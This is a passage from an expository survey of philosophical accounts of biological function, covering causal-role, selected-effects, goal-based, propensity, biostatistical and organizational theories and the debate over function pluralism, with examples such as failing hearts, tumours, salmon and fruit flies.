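A part of a mechanism may itself be a mechanism, so Craver describes its activity in three ways. Taken in isolation, the heart contracts. In context, its contraction drives blood around the body. A constitutive description explains how the heart's own parts produce the contraction. Together, these descriptions connect the levels, because pumping is both the heart's role in circulation and the capacity explained by its muscle and valves. Craver counts placing a part in its context as a form of explanation in its own right, so on his view discovering a part's role explains something about the part as well as the whole.

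### Anatomy without selection history

In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) make the case for this notion of function in evolutionary biology. They argue that anatomists need the concept of a causal role partly because anatomists can seldom find out what selection favoured.

They imagine an anatomist who studies how a fish's jaw crushes things. If one strong muscle clamps two bones together, a functional analysis adds little. But suppose the jaw rolls and grinds, and a fairly weak muscle moves one bone into a supporting position at the right moment. The muscle's function is then to move that bone, and the analysis explains how weak parts produce a powerful bite. The anatomist may have chosen this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis doesn't use that fact. The muscle's function in crushing would be the same even if the fish also used its jaws to make mating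 sounds.

The anatomists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert used an even broader notion in 1965, in which a part's functions include everything its form enables it to do, whether or not the animal ever does it. They thought it reasonable to test a muscle at 40% of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10% in life. Such unused abilities matter to evolutionary biologists because a later species may use them.

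Selected effects are much harder to establish, and insect wings are one of the better cases. Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of early insects in 1985 and found that very short wings did not help with flight but did help an insect warm up. Wings may therefore have spread at first because they collected heat, and selection for flight may have begun only once they reached a certain size, though nobody knows when that happened. Biologists could at least study wings by building models and applying the physics of air flow, which they cannot do for many structures that are hundreds of millions of years old.

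It is also hard, even in living populations, to tell which trait selection favours, because traits change together. Suppose biologists mark some insects and find that those that can fly longer mate more often. They then know that selection favours longer flight, but not which trait it favours for producing longer flight. Wing area, muscle chemistry and the nervous system may all change along with flight time, and so may leg length, which has no obvious connection with flying.

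These are difficulties in finding out what selection favoured, and Amundson and Lauder describe their reservations as mainly about evidence. A trait could have a selected function that nobody ever discovers. Evidence is sometimes available, as the work on zebra stripes shows. Paleontologists do ask historical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2011 paper that called for more data on whether early dinosaur feathers served for display or for warmth. Fossils are also awkward for the causal-role account, because anatomists cannot measure the pull of a muscle that has rotted away and have to infer it from the bones and from living relatives.

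Even so, the argument shows that evolutionary biology needs functions other than selected effects. Emerson, for example, studied the bones that support the forelimbs of frogs. In several lineages, the original arrangement of these bones predicted how their shape would later change, even though the frogs lived in different environments. Research like this traces how structures and their roles have changed, and biologists can do it without knowing what selection favoured.

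### Rainbows and tumours

A definition that accepts any capacity of any system assigns functions to things that seem unlikely to have them. *A Plea for the Plurality of Function* (Cheng, 2016) collects examples from critics. Mist would have the function of making rainbows, rocks in a river that of widening its delta, and a piece of dirt stuck in a pipe that of regulating water flow.

Diseases are a more serious case for Cummins's definition. An explanation of how a tumour kills might cite the blood vessels that feed it and the cells that break away and spread. Under the definition, these parts have functions relative to the tumour's capacity to kill, although most people would deny that they are for killing the patient.

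Cummins himself answers that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity it explains and different in type from it, and when the parts' organisation is complex. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the heart's changing rate explains why the combined noise speeds up and slows down. This explanation is true, but it accounts for a noise by citing smaller noises, and there is almost no organisation to describe. Cummins concludes that there is little point in speaking of functions here, though he admits that such cases differ from more interesting ones only in degree.

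Amundson and Lauder apply the same test to clouds and tectonic plates, which critics have also used as counterexamples. Scientists do not analyse either in this way, because their parts lack the necessary organisation. Craver's requirement that the system be a mechanism likewise excludes mere collections, such as the portions of gin.

But these conditions do not exclude the tumour. Its vessels and cells are simpler than the process that kills the patient and differ from it in type, and that process depends on how they interact. Excluding the tumour would require limiting which capacities count.

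Cummins rejects limiting functions to contributions to health and survival, and gives two counterexamples. In some species of salmon, using the sex organs kills the fish, yet the organs have a function. Adrenalin helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not its function. He also argues against limiting functions to whatever helps an organism maintain its species, although this limit gives the right answer about salmon. If flying stopped helping pigeons, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators, he thinks biologists would still say that their wings are for flying, and would still want to explain how the wings make flight possible.

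Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use a narrower notion of function than Cummins's, and explain how bodies work by referring to normal, proper functions. Cummins's original definition does not capture these functions, which may be selected functions. A tumour's blood vessels would have no proper function of helping to kill. If Neander is right, the limit on which capacities count as functions has to come from outside Cummins's account.

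Cheng prefers to accept the odd results. He argues that Cummins was giving scientists a technical term, not describing ordinary speech, so "the function" can be read as "a salient effect". It sounds strange to say that an oncogene, a gene that can cause cancer, has the function of killing people, but nobody would deny that killing people is one of its salient effects. This reading removes the strangeness but loses the point of Cummins's definition, which was that a function helps to explain a capacity of a larger system. An effect can be salient without helping to explain any such capacity.

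A better way to accept the result is to state the function relative to a capacity. A researcher who wants to stop a tumour has to know what its blood vessels contribute to its growth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that researchers describe the normal functioning of cancers. The vessels' contribution can harmlessly be called a function relative to the tumour's growth. It would be a mistake to drop "relative to the tumour's growth" and conclude that the vessels are for making people ill.

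### What depends on the investigator

Under Cummins's definition, the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. Cummins notes that if a psychologist explained some mental disposition by citing the heart's regular thumps, it would not even sound odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. Whether an analysis is interesting enough to justify speaking of functions is also partly a matter of judgement.

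Once somebody has chosen the capacity, the rest is a matter of fact and does not depend on anyone's interests. The heart either can pump or cannot, and oxygen delivery either depends on its pumping or does not. An investigator who thought that the liver pumped the blood would be wrong, however useful the idea seemed. Functions are relative in the same way as speed. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but neither is a matter of opinion.

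It is less clear whether the levels of a mechanism are independent of the investigator. Craver thinks they are, although he also thinks functions depend on perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these views conflict, because scientists use functions to decide what counts as a mechanism, so if functions depend on perspective, the levels do too. The heart is still inside the body whatever anyone is studying, but whether it counts as a component of the mechanism in question depends on the investigator's perspective.

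### Hearts that cannot pump

Cummins denies that a heart that cannot pump has the function of pumping, because his definition requires a part to be able to perform its function. He allows that people sometimes speak differently about artifacts, for example by saying that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot. He thinks this reflects the designer's intentions, which play no part in the functional analyses that natural scientists give.

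Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing a failing heart with other hearts, which requires some way of recognising it as a heart. Neander argued in 1991 that most biological categories can be defined only by function, and that physical form alone could never distinguish hearts from everything else. If so, a causal-role theorist would have to take the category "heart" from the selected-effects account.

Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists classify most parts without using functions. "Kneecap" names a bone by what it does, but anatomists call the same bone the "patella" even in species where it does not cover the knee. They recognise a part by its connections to its neighbours, its fine structure and its origin in the embryo. The cells of mammalian heart muscle, for instance, are joined by specialised discs that no other tissue has, so a specialist with a microscope could identify a badly malformed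 heart that had never pumped. Amundson and Lauder concede that these criteria would not pick out the heart of a mollusc, which evolved separately. "Heart" does name a function when it covers both mammals and molluscs, but doctors rarely need to use the word that broadly.

This explains why a broken heart is still a heart, but it does not show that the heart is supposed to pump. If the standard is what most hearts do, then a disease that weakened nearly everyone's heart would lower the standard, and the weak hearts would no longer count as failing. The selected-effects account avoids this problem because its standard depends on what ancestral hearts did, which no present disease can change.

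Paul Davies argues that the selected-effects account cannot explain malfunction either, because it sorts traits by the very effects that selection favoured. Metapsychology's *Norms of Nature*, a review of the 2001 book in which he makes this argument, explains that he starts from the premise that selection requires a general type of trait with variants, only some of which are favoured. In the standard example, soot blackened the trees around Manchester, and dark wings hid peppered moths from birds while pale wings did not. Hiding moths against soot became a function of dark wings but not of wings in general, since otherwise every pale wing would have been malfunctioning. Davies concludes that a trait has the function only if it has the property that selection favoured. A heart that cannot pump lacks that property, so it belongs to the general type but not to the type with the function, and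 therefore is not malfunctioning.

Most failing hearts once worked, which weakens Davies's argument. Even if a heart must be able to pump to join the functional type, it does not follow that it leaves the type when it loses that ability. Davies needs a separate argument for that, and without one his charge applies only to hearts that were defective from the start.

Ema Sullivan-Bissett proposes a way to include those hearts as well, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a structural condition on how traits are sorted. A trait must descend from ancestors that selection favoured for doing something, and its physical structure must fall within the range produced by developing roughly as those ancestors did. In Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, a mutation in a single gene often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The rest of development is nearly normal, so the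 result counts as a malfunctioning heart. A shapeless lump of tissue would fall outside the range, so it would have no function and could not malfunction.

This answers Davies's charge, because the success of hearts that pumped can explain the existence of a wider type that includes some hearts that cannot pump. It is hard to say how wide the type should be. If it is too wide, a pale moth wing might count as a failed dark one, and if it is too narrow, badly malformed hearts are not hearts. Sullivan-Bissett accepts some vagueness here, on the grounds that any account of function will have borderline cases. The two sides are now closer, since both rely on structure to recognise a broken heart, but they still differ over whether the standard it fails to meet comes from past selection or from comparison with other hearts.

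Davies and Wouters would give up the standard, and Wouters blames the prominence of malfunction on the philosophy of mind. Sullivan-Bissett separates the project of giving an account of biological practice from that of explaining mental content by biological function. The first may be able to do without malfunction, but the second cannot, because it explains a mistaken perception or belief as something failing to do what it is supposed to do.

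## Views that tie functions to present goals, fitness or self-maintenance

On the causal-role account, a tumour's blood vessels have functions because investigators may choose any capacity they want to explain. Other dispositional accounts also base functions on present capacities, but restrict which ones count. On some, only contributions to an organism's goals count; on others, only contributions to its survival and reproduction, or to its continued existence. A goal-based account first has to define "goal" without assuming a mind, since plants and kidneys don't have one.

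### Negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a definition of purposeful behaviour that applies to both animals and machines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. This became a founding idea of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

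A thermostat closes such a gap by comparing the room's temperature with a setting, then turning the heating on if the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response opposes the error. The human body does something similar when it sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold.

The response has to be the right strength. Suppose a heating and cooling system checks a room every few minutes and changes the temperature by *k* times the gap between the room and the setting. After each check:

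new gap = (1 − *k*) × old gap

If the room starts 4 degrees too cold and *k* is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. If *k* is 2.5, the room becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients have no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback used in purposeful movement.

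On their definition, behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, and reaching that condition requires signals from the goal at some point. A torpedo that steers towards its target qualifies, but a clock does not, because although people make clocks for a purpose, a clock's movement has no final condition.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) objects that a goal must belong to an agent. The torpedo's target matters only to the people who built and fired it, whereas an animal seeks food for itself, and feedback does not explain this difference. The objection has little force if being goal-directed only means tending to reach an end state, which a thermostat does regardless of who chose the setting. But a theory of function may need more than a tendency, because the system's goal has to set the standard that its parts are supposed to meet.

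### Marbles and dried-up streams

Ernest Nagel looked for features that all goal-directed systems share. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes the two main ones. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. It has persistence if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove more water when a person drinks a lot and less when the person is dehydrated.

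A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom, and rolls back there after a push, but it doesn't seem to have a goal. Nagel tried to exclude it with an orthogonality condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. Air temperature and the amount of sweat could vary independently if the body did not link them, but the force that returns the marble follows directly from how far the push has moved it.

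Goals that do not exist cause more trouble. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. The stream can send no signals, and no adjustment will get the fish there. (A thermostat does not have this problem because its setting is inside it, so it keeps comparing the room with 20 degrees even when the boiler is broken.) One could reply that the salmon *would* reach the stream if it still existed, but the same journey would also bring the fish to the gravel of the stream bed and to other salmon. Okasha thinks that behaviour leaves it largely open which of these ends is the goal, so he would rather look inside the system.

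For Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, chiefly a set of instructions in the DNA, guides it to an end point. The program exists before a salmon starts its journey, so the salmon can have the goal of reaching its stream whether or not the stream is still there. Okasha doubts that genomes contain such programs, because the activity of genes depends so much on their surroundings. He suggests that goal-directed systems may instead have an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. This works well for the salmon, but Okasha admits that it is more controversial to say that a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

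His suggestion could also make a theory of function circular. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) point out in *Functions* that many philosophers expect to explain representation partly in terms of function. Those philosophers cannot then explain functions by goals and goals by representations.

Philosophers discussed goals as much as functions until the later twentieth century, and Okasha gives several reasons why they stopped discussing goals. Cybernetics became less prominent, and the definitions of goal-directedness had conceptual faults. Biologists use the word "function" constantly but seldom speak of goals, so philosophers who wanted to analyse the language of science concentrated on functions. Okasha suspects that goal-directed processes have little in common. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't explain how a salmon finds its stream, and people may group the two together only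 because both look as if a mind directs them.

The goal of a behaviour can also differ from its function. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. Larry Wright called constant light the goal of this movement and a constant supply of oxygen its function. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees with Wright that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal. Defining functions by goals therefore requires specifying which goals count, rather than including every state that feedback maintains.

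### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea and colleagues explain goal-directedness by what surrounds a system instead of what is inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their field theory holds that a larger "upper-level field" directs the things within it without fully determining their behaviour. In a developing embryo, for example, a gradient of gene activity across regions directs the cells.

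The theory offers a simple explanation of persistence, since a cell or animal that strays a little is still inside the field. It may also help explain how behavior can be directed at a goal that doesn't exist. If the Earth's magnetic field guides a salmon for part of its journey, it does so whether or not the salmon's home stream still exists.

The theory is also meant to cover non-living systems, and according to the encyclopedia, García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that it is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology. The marble is again a problem, because gravity directs it to the bottom of the bowl from anywhere on the side. A field theorist could accept that the marble is goal-directed in a minimal sense, but then goal-directedness cannot distinguish the systems whose parts have functions, because no part of a marble has one.

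### Chances of survival

On the propensity theory of Bigelow and Pargetter, a trait has a function when it gives its bearer a propensity that improves the bearer's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency that may never show itself, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A bee's sting therefore has a function even though most bees never use it. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open exactly how to measure the improvement, but the simplest version compares two probabilities:

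P(survival with the trait) > P(survival without it)

Sweating meets this condition if animals that can sweat are more likely to survive hot weather than they would be otherwise.

Bigelow and Pargetter model functions on biological fitness. Fitness can explain survival if it is a tendency to survive that organisms have beforehand, but not if "the fittest" just means "those that survived". They want functions to explain survival in the same way, so that a trait can spread *because* it has a function. On the selected-effects account, a new trait cannot spread for that reason, because it has no function yet.

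The propensity theory gives a useful new organ a function as soon as it appears. Bigelow and Pargetter also imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. As with Swampman, the selected-effects account would give the hearts there no function, and Bigelow and Pargetter find this implausible. On their theory, the function of those hearts would be to pump blood.

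The hardest case for Bigelow and Pargetter is the sound of the heart. Doctors use it to diagnose disease, so it now helps people survive, and the theory implies that its function is to alert doctors. They admit that this seems wrong. They answer that the sound, an unavoidable by-product of pumping, helps the person survive but does not help heart sounds persist, because everyone with a beating heart would have them anyway. The distinction is reasonable, but it adds a requirement that the effect help keep the trait in existence, as well as help the trait's bearer. Etiological accounts have nearly the same requirement about the past.

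The theory may also produce too many functions. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) repeats Peter McLaughlin's objection that, for any effect of a trait, one can imagine a situation in the animal's ordinary habitat in which that effect would save its life. If a small chance of this is enough, every trait has an endless list of functions. Bigelow and Pargetter mention the option of requiring a significant increase in the chance of survival, but they do not say how large it should be.

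The theory also has difficulty with malfunction. If somebody's heart fails, the theory can still give a function to the person's healthy kidneys, because they would aid survival in a body whose other organs worked. But a kidney that cannot filter blood does not improve anyone's chances of survival, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. The theory could avoid this problem by basing a kidney's function on what kidneys usually do, as Christopher Boorse does.

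### What is typical of the species

On Boorse's biostatistical theory, a part's function is the contribution that parts of its type typically make to survival and reproduction within a reference class, such as adults of the same sex and species. A heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning because other hearts in its reference class typically do pump. Bigelow and Pargetter agree that such statistics are important evidence of what a trait tends to do, but they do not define functions by them, because how often a trait has an effect can differ from its propensity to have it.

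In 2010, Elselijn Kingma raised a difficult case for Boorse. What an organ should do depends on the situation, since a stomach should digest food faster after a meal than during a sprint. Boorse's standard must therefore be what organs typically do in a given situation. But a large overdose of paracetamol typically damages the liver, so by that standard a liver that fails after an overdose is doing what it should, and the patient is not ill.

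Justin Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini answered Kingma with a revised theory, announced in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (Brains Blog, 2011). It requires a part to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, which allows digestion to slow down during a sprint. The theory also gives the right answer about the overdose, provided that "appropriate" does not simply mean "typical". The appropriate rate could be the one that would keep the patient alive, but then the standard comes from the organism's needs rather than from statistics.

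### Four biological goals

Piccinini has since developed a goal-contribution account on which needs of this kind set the standard. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define functions as the regular contributions that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals. The four goals they list are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. These are ends that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. They are not goals in the cybernetic sense, because a trait can contribute to them without any feedback.

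Neurons, for example, transmit signals and also give off heat. Signal transmission regularly helps an animal survive, while the heat is incidental, so only transmission is a function. The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. Dong and Piccinini imagine somebody who leaves the office to buy painkillers for a headache and so escapes a bomb. The headache saved that person's life, but saving lives this way is not a function of headaches because they don't do it regularly.

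Like Godfrey-Smith's version of the causal-role account, this account explains malfunction by reference to what parts of the same type generally do. But an organ that slows down is not always malfunctioning. During hard exercise, blood goes to the muscles and digestion slows, which serves the body's needs at that moment.

On this account, a trait does not need a history of selection to have a function. Dong and Piccinini's example is a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a sugar its ancestors could not use. The mutation has a function immediately, because it already helps the bacterium survive. Selection can explain how organisms came to have parts that serve the four goals, but it is not part of the definition of function.

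Selection may be hard to leave out altogether, because the goal of helping includes helping other species. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the warblers feed the chicks. In some places this happens often enough to look regular, but raising cuckoos is surely not a function of the warblers' feeding behaviour. The obvious explanation is that selection favoured feeding because it helped the warblers' own young. Dong and Piccinini could avoid mentioning selection by answering that feeding a cuckoo prevents the warblers from reproducing. They would then need to say why reproduction outweighs helping in this case, since they count both as goals.

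### The heart and the organism

Mossio and colleagues want a goal that does not have to come from a list. They start from systems that keep themselves going, such as a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the movement of hot air draws in oxygen. The flame can burn only under these conditions, which would end if it went out. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence "closure".

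They argue that closure provides both a goal, which is to remain in a state in which the system can exist, and a standard, which is that the system must behave in certain ways or disappear. Neither depends on what an investigator finds interesting. But one might ask why a system is *supposed* to do something just because it will disappear otherwise, since a flame that goes out has not done anything wrong.

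On self-maintenance views, the parts of a flame have no functions, because its molecules all contribute to one overall pattern and none has a distinct job. A living cell makes separate structures that help to maintain it in different ways. For example, its membrane keeps substances at the right concentration, while its DNA serves as a template for new proteins to replace those that decay.

On their organizational account, a trait has a function when three conditions hold:

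1. The trait helps to maintain the organisation of a system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces various structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the first condition because the rest of the body depends on the blood it pumps. It meets the second because the body built the heart and keeps it alive. The third holds because the body also makes lungs, kidneys and many other parts with different jobs. The heart is there partly because it pumps, since the organism would die without the pumping, and the heart with it. This explanation fits Wright's definition of a function without reference to ancestors or selection.

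A part can have a function even if the organism could live without it. Mossio and colleagues accept that an organism can maintain itself in more than one way, and on their account a part has a function if the organism's present way of maintaining itself depends on it. This would answer Cummins's objection to Nagel about the left kidney, because while the body has two kidneys, both contribute to how it maintains itself.

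Garson thinks that organizational accounts give functions to too many things. One of his examples, according to Colombo's review of Garson's *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, is the panic attack. A panic attack can make someone afraid of having another, and that fear can bring one on. If a function is whatever a trait does that helps it persist, then causing this fear is a function of panic attacks, although scientists normally consider the attacks dysfunctional. The objection works against an account that requires only persistence. It is weaker against the three conditions above, because an attack that keeps causing further attacks does not thereby help maintain the rest of the organism.

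### Sperm and donkeys

Sperm are a harder case because they do little or nothing to keep alive the animal that makes them, so they seem to fail the first condition. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the example of the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon. These calls help the goslings but not the parent.

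Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by treating a parent and its offspring as one larger system that lasts longer than either of them. Sperm help maintain this larger system by producing its next members, and the system in turn produces sperm.

Artiga and Martínez argue that this solution turns the organizational account into an etiological one. Their example is the semen of a particular donkey. It may never fertilise anything, so its function cannot come from its own effects. According to the enlarged account, it has its function because donkey semen has helped to maintain a line of donkeys, and that line has produced this donkey and its semen. On this account, then, the semen exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, which is how an etiological account explains its function.

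If Artiga and Martínez are right, the organizational account also loses one of its main advantages. Mossio and colleagues had complained that selected-effects accounts make a trait's function independent of what it does now. On the organizational account, the function of the donkey's semen would be equally independent of what that semen does. Artiga and Martínez argue that the two theories are alike in this respect, but they do not regard it as a serious fault in either, because a defective organ can have a function it cannot perform.

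Mossio and Saborido replied in *Functions, organization and etiology*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their group holds that closure explains the persistence of traits atemporally. The explanation relies on sperm and organisms depending on each other, just as hearts and bodies do, regardless of which came first. This describes sperm coherently as a type, but it is less helpful for one donkey's unused semen, which does not maintain anything and can belong to the pattern only because it resembles or descends from semen that does.

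Artiga and Martínez think their conclusion extends to other traits, but the heart seems different. A heart exists today partly because it was pumping yesterday, so its function depends on history in a broad sense. However, that history belongs to one organism and involves neither ancestors nor selection.

### Whether any of these accounts avoids history

Garson went further in 2019 and argued that all the leading theories meant to do without history depend on it somewhere. He found this dependence in Boorse's idea of what is typical, in the propensity theory's "natural habitat" and in the causal-role account's treatment of malfunction. A world that came into existence five minutes ago is a useful test, because it should be hard to assign functions there under a theory that depends on history.

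Boorse's theory needs some history to handle sudden disasters. If nearly everybody went blind tomorrow, blindness would be typical, so eyes that could not see would not count as malfunctioning. Boorse can avoid this by measuring what is typical over a longer period that includes the years before. Functions then depend on what eyes did in the past, but not on why they evolved. In the five-minute-old world, hearts would soon have a record of pumping, but a bee's sting might have no record. The theory could then give the sting a function only by considering what stings can do.

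Garson has clear evidence in the case of the propensity theory, because Bigelow and Pargetter write that after a sudden change in the environment, a creature's "natural habitat" is at first its previous environment. They could remove this reference to the past by always specifying the environment. A fish's gills would then have a function relative to water but none relative to the deck of a boat. But people ordinarily think that gills are for breathing in water wherever the fish is, and a theory without a natural habitat cannot explain why water matters more than the deck. This would rarely cause difficulty in the five-minute-old world, because most fish would be in water.

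Garson's argument about the causal-role account applies only to versions that allow for malfunction, such as Godfrey-Smith's, and so not to Cummins's. Godfrey-Smith's version has to classify a broken heart as a heart. Identifying the heart by its descent would bring in the past, but the discs between heart-muscle cells, which Amundson and Lauder mention, would identify a heart even five minutes after it came into existence.

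The newer goal-contribution account raises a similar question about the word "regular". If it means that a type of trait has often contributed in the past, the account depends on history as Boorse's does. But Dong and Piccinini give the bacterium's new mutation a function immediately, when it has no such record. They therefore seem to need regularity to be a tendency, which would bring their account closer to the propensity theory.

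If the second of the organizational account's three conditions requires the body to have built the heart, the heart would not meet it in the five-minute-old world, because no body there built anything. If the body only has to maintain the heart, the heart would meet the condition almost immediately, because it and the rest of the body would already be keeping each other alive. On Artiga and Martínez's reading, sperm would not meet it until earlier sperm had produced some of the animals that carried them.

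## The pluralist view that biology needs more than one concept of function

Function pluralists hold that biologists use more than one concept of function, and that each is correct for the kind of explanation it serves. Most distinguish selected effects, which explain why a trait exists, from causal roles, which explain how a system works.

### Two questions about the same part

In 1993, Godfrey-Smith argued that philosophers should accept both concepts of function and keep them "strictly distinct", a view he took from Millikan. One of his examples is myelin, the sheath around some nerve fibres. A biologist might say that the function of myelin is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances. This claim may be meant to explain why animals have myelin, which they do because it helped their ancestors in this way. It may also be part of an explanation of how the brain performs some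 complex task. The claim could be true in both senses, but an experiment on living nerves could show that the task depends on efficient signalling without showing why myelin evolved.

His argument starts from the kinds of explanation that science contains:

1. Selection is real, and biologists can explain some traits by what earlier instances of those traits did.
2. Complex, organised systems are also real, and biologists can explain what they do by what their parts do.
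3. No single explanatory project covers both.
4. A function is an effect that matters to an explanation, so there are two concepts of function.

Merging the concepts would hide the difference between contributing usefully to a system and being there because of that contribution. Godfrey-Smith suspects that people expect a single concept because biology inherited the word "function" from before Darwin, when functions were closely connected with design. He sees "no strong reason for using the same word" today, though he doubts that biologists could be persuaded to change.

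Defenders of a unified concept have to reject the third step. They need to show that the two explanations belong to one project, not just that both refer to useful effects.

### How widely philosophers accept it

Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, names thirteen authors who accept some form of pluralism. They include Millikan and Neander, who founded the selected-effects account, and Amundson and Lauder, who defended causal roles. Davini (2022), in *Function Pluralism in Biology. An Open Problem*, writes that the "vast majority" of philosophers of biology are pluralists. Neither gives survey figures, so the evidence that pluralism is widely accepted comes from what philosophers have published. That evidence is still fairly good, because the pluralists include people who had argued for opposite sides.

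The main argument for pluralism is that biologists use the word "function" in different ways. When Caro and colleagues wrote about the function of zebra stripes, they wanted to know why zebras have them. Kathleen Prudic and colleagues studied the function of eyespots on butterfly wings, but Garson reports that they only wanted to show how eyespots help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away from vital organs. This difference supports having two concepts, but it does not show that the second must be Cummins's. Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, which defines functions by chances of survival, would fit the eyespots equally well.

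### Kitcher's appeal to design

In *Function and Design* (1993), Kitcher tried to unite the two concepts through the idea of design, which he thought could come from human intentions or natural selection. As Godfrey-Smith describes the proposal, design can give a part its function directly, when the part is there because of what it does, or indirectly, when the part helps a designed system meet some demand, whatever the part's own origin.

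Kitcher imagines a screw that falls into a machine and happens to connect two pieces. The machine would not work without this connection, but the designer had not realised it was needed. Kitcher concludes that the screw has the function of connecting the pieces, although nobody put it there to do so.

Godfrey-Smith tests the proposal on fruit flies discussed by the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Small flies dry out more easily, so flies need to be larger where the air is dry. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool places are dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the flies are small where they need to be large. In both regions, the effect of heat on growth is an unavoidable result of the flies' metabolism.

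On Kitcher's account, the metabolism of the Middle Eastern flies seems to have the function of adjusting their size to the humidity. Godfrey-Smith considers this adjustment just good luck, and argues that calling it a function blurs the line between selected effects and lucky benefits. Kitcher could exclude the fly case by requiring that selection favoured the part for its contribution, but then the screw would also lose its function, and little of the indirect route would remain.

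Kitcher must also deny functions to parts of systems that nobody designed and selection did not shape. He considers it an advantage that rocks in a river do not have the function of widening its delta. Godfrey-Smith replies that a contribution to a river is as real as a contribution to vision, and that parts of the eye differ only in also having selected functions. He applies the same reasoning to a mutated stretch of DNA in a tumour. Its selected function may be to limit cell division, but its role in the tumour is to make cells divide too much. That effect is a function relative to the tumour, though it is a malfunction by the standard of selection. Kitcher would recognise only the function of limiting division.

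Kitcher's view is closer to ordinary speech, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it is about as good as a unified theory can be. But it achieves unity by counting some lucky benefits as functions and excluding some real contributions. The fly example shows that this can misrepresent how a trait arose.

### Griffiths and the functions of ancestors

Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, connects the two concepts more simply. He uses "proper function" for what a thing is for. Like Buller, he finds a trait's proper functions through a causal-role analysis of how the organism's ancestors survived and reproduced. These functions are the contributions for which selection favoured the trait.

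The liver stores glycogen and secretes bile. These activities helped ancestral animals survive, which helps explain why animals have livers. A liver can also house parasitic flukes. Housing flukes is a function relative to the animal's capacity to die of an infestation, but it is not a proper function because it does not explain why animals have livers.

Griffiths gives up less than Kitcher, but his account also unifies less. He shows that selected effects are causal roles that ancestors' traits once played, but not that every causal role is a selected effect, or that explaining how ancestors survived is the same as explaining why their descendants have livers. A pluralist can accept all of this, and Garson counts Griffiths as a pluralist.

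Artifacts make a unified theory of function even harder to achieve. Griffiths treats design as a kind of selection in which the designer imagines several alternatives and picks the one that seems to work best. Some old racing cars had tapered tails that were meant to reduce drag but never did, because the designers had a false theory. Reducing drag was still the tail's function, because the designers imagined it doing so. Natural selection, however, can only favour a trait for what it actually does. If pigeon breeders choose long tails in the false belief that long tails make the birds faster, the tail's artifact function is speed, but its biological function is to fool the breeders. Griffiths therefore says that he has no unified theory of proper functions, only a general account of how either kind of selection lets a function explain why something exists.

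Denis Walsh and André Ariew proposed a hierarchy of functions in 1996. The most general definition, at the top, is that a part's function is its contribution to some activity of a system. Evolutionary functions are contributions to survival and reproduction, and they are divided into past and present contributions. Cusimano and Sterner, in *Integrative Pluralism for Biological Function*, object that selection can favour an animal's body size, which is not a part of the animal. This seems easy to fix by letting a property of the whole animal count as a contribution. A more serious limitation is that the general definition doesn't settle which question a biologist is answering. Someone who knows only that myelin contributes to some activity can't tell whether that contribution explains why animals have it.

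### Different fields or different questions

Garson distinguishes two forms of pluralism. Between-discipline pluralists hold that biologists in each branch mostly use one concept of function, for example selected effects in evolutionary biology and causal roles in neuroscience. Within-discipline pluralists expect biologists in any branch to use both. According to Davini, most philosophers of biology hold the between-discipline view. If that view is correct, one can usually tell what a biologist means by "function" from their field.

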